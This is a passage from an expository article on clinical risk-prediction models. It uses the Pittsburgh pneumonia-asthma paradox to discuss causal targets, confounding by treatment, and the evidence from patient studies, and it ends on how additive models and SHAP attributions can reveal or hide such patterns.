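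The hypothetical target is a risk under a stated treatment, in this case no transplant. It resembles what mediation analysis calls a *controlled direct effect*, the effect that remains when the mediator is fixed at one value. Estimating this risk requires three strong assumptions. *Exchangeability* means that the researchers have measured and corrected for everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. *Consistency* means that a patient's untreated risk would be the same in a world without the treatment as in the real one. *Positivity* means that the data include both treated and untreated patients of every kind. The pneumonia records cover only inpatients, so they violate positivity completely for the choice between home and hospital, and no method could estimate the risk at home from them alone.

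Developers often don't state the target. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict death on dialysis. For five of these, the developers stopped counting follow-up at transplant, which implies the hypothetical target, but they didn't explain what this meant for the predicted risk. For five others, they didn't report how they had handled transplants.

Even a named treatment may still be ambiguous. Luijken, Morzywołek and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-based decision making*, ask developers to specify the patients, the moment of use, the treatment options and their duration, the outcome and its time horizon, and the inputs. In one of their examples, for a woman at the start of labour, "vaginal delivery" can mean vaginal delivery whatever happens, or vaginal delivery with a caesarean later if usual practice calls for one, and the risks may differ. "Sent home" is ambiguous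 in the same way, because a pneumonia patient who stays at home for 30 days whatever happens runs a greater risk than one who comes back when the breathing gets worse.

### Adding treatment as an input

One apparent remedy is to add each patient's treatment to the model's inputs. A doctor could then enter "ward care" for an asthmatic patient and see the predicted risk. This works in the invented example if doctors choose patients for intensive care regardless of how ill they are. The records would then show the correct death rates, 20% for asthmatic patients on the ward and 12% for the other patients there.

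In practice doctors tend to pick the sicker patients. Suppose that they do so here, that severity is not among the inputs, and that the averages for each group stay as they were:

| Patients | Share of their group | Risk if given ward care | Observed death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthmatic, on a ward | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Asthmatic, in intensive care | 90% | 22% | 8% |
| Other, on a ward | 80% | 7% | 7% |
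| Other, in intensive care | 20% | 32% | 25% |

If every patient were treated on a ward, the risk of death would still be 20% for asthmatic patients and 12% for the others, and the overall death rates are still 7.4% and 10.6%. But with treatment as an input, the model predicts a risk of 2% for asthmatic patients on a ward and 7% for other patients on a ward. Asthma therefore looks protective even when treatment is held fixed, and the 2% is a worse guide than the original 7.4% to whether an asthmatic patient can safely be sent home. Intensive care also seems to raise the risk in both groups, although it lowers the risk for patients who receive it by 14 points if they have asthma and 7 points if they don't.

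Training only on untreated patients would produce the same 2% and 7%. Van Geloven and colleagues make this point about PREDICT, where a model restricted to people without medication would still estimate the woman's risk at around 8%. They also cite a review of 58 studies of ECMO, a treatment that uses a heart-lung machine. All 58 included only patients who received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

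The same researchers set out conditions that must hold for a prediction under a chosen treatment to be valid. The other inputs must account for the common causes of treatment and outcome, the selection of patients must not have created a false link between the two, and none of these inputs may be a consequence of the treatment. It is doubtful that the pneumonia data meet the last condition, because some findings date from the second day in hospital. Developers usually choose inputs for predictive accuracy, which does not ensure that any of these conditions is met. A randomised trial avoids the confounding because chance decides who gets the treatment. Without one, researchers need causal methods and data rich enough to support them.

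Treatment that starts after the prediction is also a problem, because nobody can enter it in advance. QRISK3, which UK doctors use to decide whether to prescribe statins, estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. Its developers ignored statins that people started during those years, so someone may appear to be at low risk because similar people later took statins. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, call this *treatment drop-in*. According to *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), models of this kind still lack the causal methods needed to predict risk under a specific intervention.

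### Harm after a model goes into use

In the first invented example, monitoring would reveal the harm, but only after patients had died. At least 20% of the asthmatic patients, whom the model rates as safest, would die. The model would no longer be well calibrated, and its AUC would drop below 0.5 because it would rank the two groups in the wrong order.

Other models can do harm and remain accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so these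 are the patients the treatment helped most. Without it they die even sooner, which widens the gap in survival between them and patients with slower-growing tumours, and the model ranks patients at least as well as before.

A falling AUC is equally ambiguous, because it can follow either harm or benefit to patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple case with one yes-or-no input, in which doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Suppose that the treatment works and that doctors now reserve it for patients with a high predicted risk. If they used to treat everyone, low-risk patients lose the treatment and do worse. If they used to treat no one, high-risk patients gain it and do better. Either way, the gap in outcomes between the groups narrows and the AUC falls. The asthma case is closer to the first scenario, in which low-risk patients lose treatment, but the proof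 doesn't cover it because past care already depended on whether a patient had asthma.

The same paper also proves that if a model is well calibrated on past patients and remains so after doctors start to base treatment on it, then it has made no difference to outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. Good calibration after deployment is therefore no evidence that a model has helped anyone. The paper recommends a trial that gives some randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

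Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, consider it overstated and misleading to claim that any non-causal prediction model may be futile or actively harmful. They argue that such a model is meant to predict the probability of an outcome from inputs that may or may not cause it. The reversal condition partly supports them. A model of risk under usual care still puts two groups in the right order unless the difference in protection exceeds the difference in danger, and for many risk factors it probably does not. The Pneumonia Severity Index is a model of this kind, and it did well in its two randomised trials, though these tested doctors using the index, not the index alone.

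## What patient studies show about asthma, care and death from pneumonia

The Pittsburgh doctors thought that asthmatic patients survived pneumonia more often because they received fast and aggressive treatment. In several studies that recorded treatment, asthmatic inpatients were less likely to die than other inpatients with pneumonia, though not in the study most like the Pittsburgh data. The findings on intensive care are mixed, and none of the studies can show that care caused the lower risk of death.

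### Catching pneumonia and dying of it

People with asthma are two to three times as likely as others to develop pneumonia outside hospital, according to *Trends in asthma and pneumonia-related mortality in the United States*. That figure doesn't measure their risk of dying once they are ill. Suppose asthma tripled the chance of catching pneumonia and halved the chance of dying from it. People with asthma would then be 50% more likely than others to die of pneumonia, yet a hospital's records would show a lower death rate among pneumonia patients with asthma than among those without it.

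Retellings of the Pittsburgh story often confuse the risk of getting an infection with the risk of a bad outcome once infected, and so do some researchers. Zein and Erzurum, two Cleveland Clinic doctors, found less sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) among asthmatic inpatients. In *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality*, they present this as a challenge to earlier studies that linked asthma to a higher risk of invasive infection with pneumococcus, a common cause of bacterial pneumonia. The findings don't conflict, because Zein and Erzurum studied people already in hospital with an infection, while the earlier studies measured the risk of getting one.

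Dhillon, Yawn and colleagues had previously found that asthma raised the risk of serious pneumococcal disease among residents of Rochester, Minnesota. In *Impact of Asthma on the Severity of Serious Pneumococcal Disease* (2011), they examined how severe the disease was in those who caught it. Patients with asthma had about the same rate of intensive care and length of stay as the rest, but there were only 11 of them, too few to rule out a large difference. The higher risk of catching the disease was also not found everywhere. In the Swedish data of *Epidemiology of invasive pneumococcal infections*, asthma without chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) did not raise the incidence.

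The accepted explanation assumes that asthma makes pneumonia deadlier when everyone gets the same care. None of these figures shows that.

### Death rates among inpatients

Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014), in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, address the Pittsburgh question most closely. They followed 4,079 people with pneumonia over 12 years, of whom 139 (3.4%) had asthma. The asthmatic patients were less ill on arrival by three measures, including the Pneumonia Severity Index, but their mortality was similar to everyone else's. If anything, this is the opposite of the Pittsburgh pattern, in which asthmatic patients did better than their other findings suggested. However, the asthma group was small. At the Pittsburgh death rate of 10.86%, about 15 of the 139 would die, and chance alone could easily produce any number from 8 to 22.

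Zein and Erzurum studied far more patients, 23,386 with asthma and 203,603 without, from a 2012 sample of American hospital discharges. All had pneumonia, a urinary infection or a skin infection. Asthma was associated with a lower risk of sepsis-related death, both overall and within each type of infection, after adjustment for age, sex, income, race and other illnesses. But the diagnoses came from billing codes, and the adjustment did not account for how ill patients were on arrival.

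Most of the other evidence concerns flu, covid and sepsis, which overlap with pneumonia but are not the same disease. *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, 2012) studied patients from the 2009 flu pandemic. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers people with severe sepsis, and *Profile of coronavirus disease enlightened asthma as a protective factor against death* covers covid inpatients in Brazil.

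| Study | Patients | Outcome, asthma vs others | Intensive care or ventilation, asthma vs others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraneo and colleagues | 4,079 with pneumonia, 139 of them asthmatic | Similar mortality | Similar rate of mechanical ventilation |
| Zein and Erzurum | 226,989 in the US with one of three infections, 23,386 asthmatic | Fewer sepsis-related deaths (adjusted) | Odds of intensive care 20% lower (adjusted) |
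| Myles and colleagues | 1,520 in the UK with flu, 385 asthmatic | Death or high-level care: 11.2% vs 19.8% | Counted as part of the outcome |
| *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* | 2,469 with severe sepsis, 125 with stable asthma | Death within 28 days: 21.6% vs 34.4% | All in intensive care |
| *Profile of coronavirus disease enlightened asthma as a protective factor against death* | About 1.03 million in Brazil with covid, 39,772 asthmatic | Death: 30.3% vs 34.2% | Invasive ventilation: 19.5% vs 19.2% |

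In other covid studies the difference is smaller or absent. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* pools seven studies with 10,136 patients and gives an odds ratio of 0.87, meaning the odds of death were 13% lower with asthma. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.68 to 1.10 and so includes 1, which means no difference. In Japan, *Clinical trends among patients with asthma hospitalized for COVID-19* reports odds ratios of 0.84 up to June 2021 and 1.02 afterwards, neither clearly different from 1.

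### More intensive care

Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that hospitals usually admitted asthmatic pneumonia patients directly to intensive care. The later studies show nothing like this. In the UK flu data, Myles and colleagues counted patients who died or were admitted to a high-dependency or intensive care unit. Only 11.2% of asthmatic patients were in this group, which would have included most of them if they had usually gone straight to intensive care. Among American flu patients in *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection*, 38 of 137 with asthma (28%) went to intensive care or died. American hospitals may have admitted asthmatic patients differently in the late 1980s, when the Pittsburgh patients fell ill.

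The explanation could still hold in a weaker form, that asthmatic patients only get intensive care more often than others. UK covid data fit this. In *Risk of adverse outcomes in patients with underlying respiratory conditions*, Bloom, Drake and colleagues (2021) studied people admitted to hospital across the country. Adults with asthma were more likely to go to critical care than those with no known lung disease, according to Imperial College London's *Inhaled steroids may reduce risk of death from COVID-19 in asthma patients*. But patients under 50 with severe asthma had a higher risk of death.

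A comparison across covid studies also gives the weaker form little support. *Effect of Preexisting Asthma on the Risk of ICU Admission* lists 19 studies, ten of which have figures for both intensive care and death. In seven of the ten, asthmatic patients went to intensive care more often than others. If intensive care explained their survival, they should have died less often in those seven studies, but they died more often in five of them. In the remaining three, they both went to intensive care and died less often. These are crude rates, and some of the differences are tiny. Still, they suggest that a group's rate of intensive care mostly reflects how ill the group is.

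For the same reason, the lower rate of intensive care that Zein and Erzurum found does not refute the doctors' explanation. A less sick group can receive less intensive care overall, even if doctors are quicker to offer it to any given patient. A fair test would compare patients with and without asthma who were equally ill on arrival.

The sepsis study partly avoids this problem because every patient was already in intensive care, so admission itself cannot explain a difference in deaths between them. Patients with stable asthma still died less often, and after adjustment their rate of death over 28 days was 35% lower than that of patients without asthma (interval 3% to 56%; *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*). But if doctors admit asthmatic patients earlier in their illness, those patients would survive more often even without better treatment.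 In the Brazilian data, asthmatic patients died less often at every level of breathing support, including among those who needed none (11.2% against 15.8%), but this study also compares patients who may have differed in severity, as well as in age, and its rates are not adjusted for either.

### Earlier arrival and steroids

Myles and colleagues tested several explanations on the same patients, using records of their symptoms on arrival, the time since the illness began and the drugs they took. Asthmatic patients were more likely than the others to be breathless (58.4% against 30.8%) and to need oxygen (36.4% against 26%), while pneumonia was equally common in both groups, at about 17%. This is evidence against the idea that doctors admitted milder cases if the patient had asthma, but it isn't conclusive, because an asthma attack can make a person very breathless even when the infection is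 mild.

Asthmatic patients were more likely than the others to reach hospital within four days of their first symptoms (65.2% against 53.0%). They were also more likely to regularly use inhaled steroids, which reduce inflammation in the airways (52.7% against 4.5%). Both were associated with better outcomes. Antiviral drugs, antibiotics and age did not account for the difference in outcomes between the groups.

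The paper concludes that steroids and earlier admission explained the asthma pattern, but its results only weakly support this. Before adjustment, the odds ratio for a severe outcome with asthma was 0.51. Myles and colleagues reasoned that a full explanation would bring it close to 1, but adjustment raised it only to 0.62, which removes less than a third of the effect on the log-odds scale. The adjusted figure is no longer statistically significant, but its confidence interval, from 0.36 to 1.05, is consistent with both a complete explanation and almost none.

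Other studies' results on inhaled steroids also disagree. Bloom and colleagues found that asthmatic patients aged 50 and over who used inhaled steroids had lower covid mortality than patients without lung disease. Terraneo and colleagues found that long-term use made no difference to outcomes among their asthmatic pneumonia patients. *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection* notes that in the UK flu data, steroids taken before admission helped only people with asthma, so the drugs probably don't protect against flu itself.

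When deciding whether to admit a patient or send them home, it matters which treatment lowered the risk of death. A patient sent home still has their inhaler, so they keep any protection from inhaled steroids but lose the protection from hospital treatment.

Steroids given in hospital, as tablets or into a vein, are the best candidate for extra care of that second kind. In the American flu study, 61% of asthmatic patients received them, against 29% of the others, while the two groups received antiviral drugs about equally often. Doctors have good evidence that these steroids help in an asthma attack. In the UK study, steroids were associated with better outcomes in asthmatic patients and worse outcomes in everyone else. Myles and colleagues attribute this to different reasons for prescribing, since doctors may have given steroids to non-asthmatic patients mainly when they were severely ill.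 Healio's *Asthma associated with lower mortality among patients hospitalized for COVID-19* (2023) describes a study in which the same confounding by indication is obvious. Patients who received the steroid methylprednisolone into a vein had nearly five times the odds of death, which the researchers expected because doctors reserved it for severe cases. These comparisons therefore can't measure how many asthmatic patients the steroids saved.

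### Age, mistaken diagnoses and asthma itself

Patients with asthma also tend to be younger. In the study by Terraneo and colleagues, their average age was 57, compared with 66 for the other patients, and fewer of them smoked. The age difference could easily lower their crude death rate, but it cannot fully explain the Pittsburgh pattern, because the GA2M had age as an input and still gave asthma a negative term. Better general health is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the UK flu data, 40 of the 1,135 patients without asthma had weakened immune systems, compared with 2 of the 385 patients with asthma.

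Some patients recorded as having pneumonia may have had only an asthma attack. Few people die of these attacks in hospital, and the rate in *Prognostic nomogram for inpatients with asthma exacerbation* is 0.6%. Suppose that true pneumonia kills 10.9% of inpatients who have it, whether or not they have asthma, and that a fifth of the asthmatic patients recorded as having pneumonia in a database had only an attack. The asthmatic patients' recorded death rate would then be 8.8%, and asthma would look protective even with no difference in care. Myles and colleagues favour a related explanation, that the flu virus had set off attacks in some of their asthmatic patients and that hospitals can treat an attack more effectively than the infection.

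No study here measures how often hospitals record an asthma attack as pneumonia, but such errors can matter. Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues (2011), in *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records*, compared automatically selected pneumonia records with a carefully checked set and found that errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the measured mortality. Severe cases can also be left out of the pneumonia group. Rothberg, Pekow and colleagues (2014), in *Variation in Diagnostic Coding of Patients With Pneumonia*, describe how hospitals may record sepsis or respiratory failure as the main diagnosis and pneumonia as a secondary one. The Pittsburgh team selected patients by main diagnosis, so its data would be missing many of the asthmatic patients who died if hospitals filed severe cases under respiratory failure more often for patients with asthma.

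Asthma itself may also help patients survive, as Zein and Erzurum propose, though most accounts of the Pittsburgh rule treat this idea as absurd. Asthma keeps parts of the immune system active, and they suggest that this speeds up the killing of bacteria. The covid researchers in Healio's report tested one version of the idea. Patients with more eosinophils, a type of white blood cell often raised in allergic asthma, had about half the odds of death. But the odds ratio for asthma was still 0.67 after adjusting for these cells, so they did not fully explain the lower odds of death among patients with asthma.

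Asthma does not look protective in every illness. Among 137,066 UK patients with a major heart attack in *Presentation, management and mortality after a first MI*, 4.8% of those with asthma died in hospital, compared with 3.2% of the others. After adjustment for age, sex, smoking and other diseases, the odds ratio was 0.98, close to no difference. This suggests that the apparent protection in pneumonia is related to infection or breathing problems, which is consistent with both the immune explanation and the one about care.

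### What a decisive study would need

To isolate the effect of care, researchers would have to enrol people when a doctor first diagnoses pneumonia, before anyone decides between home and hospital, and measure the severity of the infection separately from any asthma attack. Myles and colleagues had no measurements of airflow, so they could not separate the two. Researchers would also need to record when each treatment began. One reason is *immortal time bias*, which *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* describes. A patient has to live long enough to receive a treatment, so if researchers count survival time from before treatment begins, the treated group contains no early deaths and the treatment looks better than it is.

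Such a study would have to be large. In the earlier invented example, 7.4% of asthmatic patients and 10.6% of the others died. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 700 asthmatic patients to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. If 3.4% of pneumonia patients have asthma, as Terraneo and colleagues found, the study would need about 20,000 patients in all. Working out the cause of the difference would require even more.

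None of the studies above meets these conditions. Terraneo and colleagues measured severity on arrival but had only 139 asthmatic patients. Myles and colleagues recorded treatments and the time to admission, but they counted intensive care as a bad outcome, so they could not test whether it saved lives. No one compared asthmatic patients at home with similar ones in hospital.

The accepted explanation is therefore unproven. Its strongest version, that asthmatic patients usually go straight to intensive care, conflicts with the studies that counted how many did. A milder version, that they come to hospital sooner and get more steroids there, is plausible, but there are several other possible explanations. This uncertainty does not make it any safer to send asthmatic patients home on the model's advice.

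### Other conditions and tests that look protective

The Pittsburgh data also made chronic lung disease look protective, and data from Missouri show a similar pattern. In *A Retrospective Analysis of the Effects of Pneumonia*, 16.5% of pneumonia patients with COPD died in hospital, compared with 18.6% of those without it. Earlier or closer care for people with a known lung disease could explain this. The difference could also be due to chance, since it is not statistically significant, and the comparison is unadjusted. In the covid studies, by contrast, COPD raised the odds of death, by 38% in the data that Healio describes and by 45% to 76% in Japan. In the UK, patients with chronic lung disease other than asthma were less likely than others to reach critical care and, from the age of 50, more likely to die.

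The best evidence that hospital routines affect patient data in this way comes from laboratory tests. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied all 669,452 patients who visited two Boston hospitals over one year. They examined whether a doctor's order for each of 272 common tests, whatever the result, helped predict three-year survival. After adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that it did for 233 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die, as expected if doctors test patients they are worried about. For the other 22, including cholesterol tests and a prostate cancer marker, patients who had the test were more likely to survive.

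A model with these 22 tests as inputs could treat a cholesterol test as protective. The two hospitals typically ordered such tests at routine check-ups, so the test would probably look protective because the patients who had it were well enough to come for a check-up. The test is then a marker of health rather than a danger that triggers treatment.

Agniel and colleagues then compared how well each test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and, for repeated tests, the time since the last one. They used generalized additive models, the same family as the 2015 pneumonia model. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of the 174 tests where either one predicted survival. Of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. Among those tested at 4 pm, the figure was 93.0% with an abnormally low count and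 91.4% with a high one. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. Survival was even lower, at 78.9%, among patients who had a normal count within a day of a previous test.

Whether the patient was in hospital explained some but not all of the link with time of day. Some tests also have natural daily rhythms, so hospital routine doesn't explain the whole pattern. The models were deliberately simple and considered one test at a time, so the effect of timing could shrink in a model that also included a patient's diagnoses and drugs.

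More data on a patient can be a sign of illness. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Those in the fourth class of a standard health scale had laboratory results on five times as many days as those in the healthiest class. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes how this pattern misled researchers, who attributed a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to the body clock until later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of the sickest patients.

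## What readable models and feature attributions display

An accurate model will learn the patterns that hospital routines leave in patient records. Whether people can find these patterns depends partly on the kind of model and partly on how a program displays it. Suppose a model that predicts death from pneumonia subtracts 0.3 from the log odds for every patient with asthma, and 10% of patients have asthma.

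### The same effect in different models

In a rule list, the effect appears as a sentence, such as "if the patient has asthma, the risk of death is 7.6%". The sentence has no minus sign, so a reader has to compare its figure with those on the other lines to see that asthma looks protective. The figure also covers only asthmatic patients who didn't match an earlier line. Rule models can also be long, and the largest in the Pittsburgh project had 427 rules.

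In a logistic regression model, the effect appears as a weight of −0.3 for asthma. Medical papers often convert such weights into odds ratios. Here the ratio is e^(−0.3), or about 0.74, so the model predicts 26% lower odds of death for a patient with asthma than for an otherwise identical patient without it.

An additive model shows the effect of asthma as a graph with one step down. Before centring, the asthma term is 0 for patients without asthma and −0.3 for patients with it. Since 10% of patients have asthma, the term averages −0.03 over all patients. Subtracting that average changes the two values to +0.03 and −0.27, but the step between them is still 0.3.

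The 2015 pneumonia paper graphed this step but did not give its size. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) report it in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, using an additive model of the same records. The odds of death were 20% lower with a history of asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower with a history of chest pain. The asthma effect would lower a 10% risk of death to about 8%. Nobody in the 1990s project noticed the chest pain effect, although it was the largest of the three.

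A 20% reduction in the odds lowers the log-odds by about 0.22. Caruana and colleagues drew all their single-input graphs on the same vertical scale, from −0.4 to 1.2, so that readers could compare them easily. A drop of 0.22 covers about a seventh of that range, while a fever above 41.5°C raises the log-odds by at least 1.

A neural network or a set of boosted trees has no weight or graph for asthma that a reader can look up, so a program has to run the model many times with different inputs and calculate an attribution from the results.

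### Calculating an attribution

Suppose that the invented model has a baseline of −2.2, and that a patient's other findings add 0.95.

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| All other terms | +0.95 | +0.95 |
| Asthma term | −0.27 | +0.03 |
| Total (log odds) | −1.52 | −1.22 |
| Predicted risk of death | 18% | 23% |

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which starts from a quantity usually written *v*(S). This is the model's average score when a program uses the patient's own values for the inputs in a set S and fills in all other inputs from randomly chosen patients. For an additive model,

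v(S) = β₀ + (sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) for inputs in S) + (sum of the average fⱼ for inputs not in S)

When asthma joins the set, the patient's own asthma term replaces the average one, and nothing else changes:

v(S with asthma) − v(S) = f(patient's asthma value) − average f

The right-hand side does not depend on which inputs were already in S, so every order gives the same number, which is the attribution. In a centred model the average of *f* is zero, so the attribution equals the height of the asthma graph at the patient's value.

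For linear models, Lundberg and Lee give the attribution as the weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value. With asthma coded as 1 and its absence as 0, this is −0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.27 for a patient with asthma and −0.3 × (0 − 0.1) = +0.03 for a patient without it, as in the table.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) that the result also holds for curves of any shape. They tested it by fitting an additive model to census data and running the standard SHAP software on the model. The attributions for the input they plotted fell almost exactly on the model's curve. A SHAP chart of an additive model therefore gives no information beyond what the model's curves already show.

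### Correlated inputs

The derivation above uses *interventional* SHAP, which fills in the missing inputs from random patients, even if the resulting combination is unlikely. *Observational* SHAP fills them in from patients who share the known values. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) applies this second method to a linear model. It proves the simple formula only for independent inputs and gives a different calculation for correlated inputs, which asthma and wheezing surely are.

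Suppose that 80 of 100 asthmatic patients wheeze, as do 120 of 900 other patients, and that the model ignores wheezing. Under observational SHAP, learning that a patient wheezes raises the chance of asthma from 10% to 40%, which moves the expected asthma term, before centring, from −0.03 to −0.12. For an asthmatic patient who wheezes, wheezing therefore gets −0.09 if it enters first, and asthma gets the remaining −0.18. If asthma enters first, it gets −0.27 and wheezing gets nothing. Averaging the two orders gives about −0.23 for asthma and −0.05 for wheezing, even though wheezing has no effect on the prediction.

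*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the interventional version "true to the model", because it credits only inputs that the model uses, and the observational version "true to the data". The interventional version is the better choice for learning what a model does with asthma, but the choice is less clear for finding real patterns in the data. In an experiment with gene activity data, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) found that two approaches recovered more of the inputs that truly mattered. One fitted a model that used few inputs and spread the credit with observational SHAP. The other fitted a model that spread its weights over correlated inputs and applied interventional SHAP.

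Fitting a model can split one effect across several related inputs before anyone calculates an attribution. If every asthmatic patient wheezed and nobody else did, a weight of −0.3 on asthma, −0.3 on wheezing or −0.15 on each would give identical predictions and fit the data equally well. The Pittsburgh inputs include asthma, wheezing, chronic lung disease and the number of diseases a patient has. A worrying effect spread over several of these could look like a few negligible ones. The disease count could also make an effect look larger than it is. If the count includes asthma and each disease adds 0.1 points, an asthmatic patient gains 0.1 from the count and loses 0.3 from the asthma term. The net effect is −0.2, so the asthma graph alone overstates the apparent protection.

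Removing asthma from the inputs would make the misleading pattern harder to see, because the model could learn part of it from wheezing instead. Caruana therefore advises developers to leave suspect inputs in the model until they have seen what it learned from them.

### Interactions

SHAP divides each interaction evenly among the inputs involved, as Bordt and von Luxburg show, so an input can have an attribution of zero even though the model uses it in several places. Suppose asthma has no effect of its own, but for one patient its interaction with young age contributes −0.4 and its interaction with low blood pressure contributes +0.4. Asthma gets half of each, for a total of zero, while young age gets −0.2 and low blood pressure gets +0.2. A doctor reading these attributions will see youth lowering the risk and low blood pressure raising it, as expected, but won't see that the model also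 uses asthma.

A GA2M would have a separate map for each of these pairs, so a reader could see the asthma effect by opening the right map. In boosted trees or a neural network, the interactions may involve many inputs at once. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest trained to predict income relied heavily on such interactions. They also found that estimates based on too few samples can show false effects for smaller groups of inputs when the real effect belongs to a larger group.

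SHAP did not exist when the Pittsburgh team rejected its neural network. Today the team could calculate a SHAP value for asthma for every patient. If the network had learned a simple asthma effect, the values for asthmatic patients would be clearly negative. An effect that changed sign with age would be harder to spot, because the values would fall on both sides of zero and might cancel out in an average. SHAP would therefore have only partly addressed the team's worry about undiscovered patterns.

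### Lists of top factors

Clinical software rarely has room for every term. Suppose that the patient in the example has four terms that differ from zero:

| Finding | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Fast breathing | +0.40 |
| Age | +0.30 |
| Asthma | −0.27 |
| Low blood albumin | +0.25 |

A list of the three factors that raise this patient's risk the most would contain fast breathing, age and low albumin. The predicted risk of 18% includes the deduction for asthma, but the screen would not show that deduction. A list sorted by the size of each factor's effect, whether it raises or lowers the risk, would put asthma third.

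Sorting by size works less well in a summary of the whole model, which averages these sizes over all patients. For asthma the average is 0.1 × 0.27 + 0.9 × 0.03, or 0.054. A condition with the same weight that affected half of all patients would score 0.15, nearly three times as much. Rare conditions therefore rank lower, even if they change the predictions for the people who have them just as much as common ones do.

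Caruana and colleagues trained a readmission model on 195,901 patients from a large hospital and tested it on 100,823 others. About 9% of patients, both in the test set and in the data overall, returned within 30 days. The model had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, but for each of three patients, the paper shows only the six terms that raised the predicted risk the most. It sorts each patient's terms from the largest increase to the largest decrease, so this short list omits any protective factors, which would be near the end of a list of thousands.

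For the two high-risk patients, both with predicted risks of about 93%, the six terms account for less than a third of the difference from the average patient on the log-odds scale. The third patient's six terms, which include endometrial cancer (+0.07), a sedative (+0.03) and a small number of outpatient visits (+0.02), add up to 0.20. On their own they would raise her risk from the average of 8.9% to about 10.6%. Her predicted risk is 8.7%, so the 4,450 terms that the paper does not show must add up to about −0.22, which more than cancels the six it does show.

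Some of this model's protective terms reflect care. A few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk, but 100 to 200 in a year lower it. Caruana and colleagues explain that many patients with that many visits are on dialysis and already receive regular outpatient care. The term for newborns is −0.04, partly because hospitals do not send them home if they seem to be at risk. This term is larger in magnitude than the 0.03 increase for people over 90, but it is far too small to appear among any patient's top six terms if the patient's other terms are like those of the high-risk patients.

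Caruana and colleagues say that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, and a doctor could in principle scroll through them. Software tends to show a much shorter list at first. *Ranking Rule-Based Automatic Explanations for Machine Learning Predictions on Asthma Hospital Encounters* describes a tool that shows a fixed number of top-ranked rules by default and lets the user ask for more.

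Reading a whole model is hard when it has thousands of inputs. *Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* advises against using its most accurate models, which include a logistic regression, because a user would have to check every input. Otherwise, the model might treat ibuprofen, which can harm the kidneys, as protective in an older patient with arthritis, and the error would go unnoticed. The paper prefers a model with fewer inputs, but acknowledges that it may fail to adjust for something important.

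### Equally accurate models with different curves

Even a reader who inspects every curve may see different patterns in another model of the same data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared several ways of fitting additive models on ten datasets, including the Pittsburgh pneumonia records. The four best methods had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, but their curves sometimes contradicted each other. In data on 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, one model suggested that race had no effect on the predicted chance of reoffending, while another showed a strong effect.

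Such differences arise partly from how many inputs a method uses. The standard EBM takes the inputs in turn, fitting each to the remaining error. Chang and colleagues also built a "best-first" version, which always picks the input that reduces the error most. This version relies on a few strong inputs and may ignore a weaker one that partly overlaps with them. In the Florida data it showed little or no effect of race, though its overall error was only 0.5% higher than the standard EBM's.

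The added error can be larger for small groups. In census data used to predict income, the best-first model's error was 5% higher overall but 19% higher for the 271 people in the smallest racial category. Asthmatic patients are also a small group, and a sparse pneumonia model could drop the asthma term with little loss of accuracy. Anyone reading that model would see no asthma problem, although correlated inputs might still carry some of the effect.

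Chang and colleagues then tested whether the curves were right. They kept the real inputs but generated new outcomes from an additive model whose curves they knew, and checked how closely each method recovered those curves. They repeated this with five different generating models and recorded each method's worst result, on a relative scale where 0 is the worst method in the comparison and 100 the best. These are some of the results for the pneumonia data:

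| Method | AUC on real outcomes | Worst score for recovering known curves |
|---|---|---|
| FLAM (flat sections with occasional jumps) | 0.853 | 64.4 |
| XGB (boosted one-split trees) | 0.850 | 60.2 |
| Standard EBM | 0.853 | 40.0 |
| Splines (smooth curves) | 0.852 | 3.6 |
| Best-first EBM | 0.847 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 0.837 | 0 |

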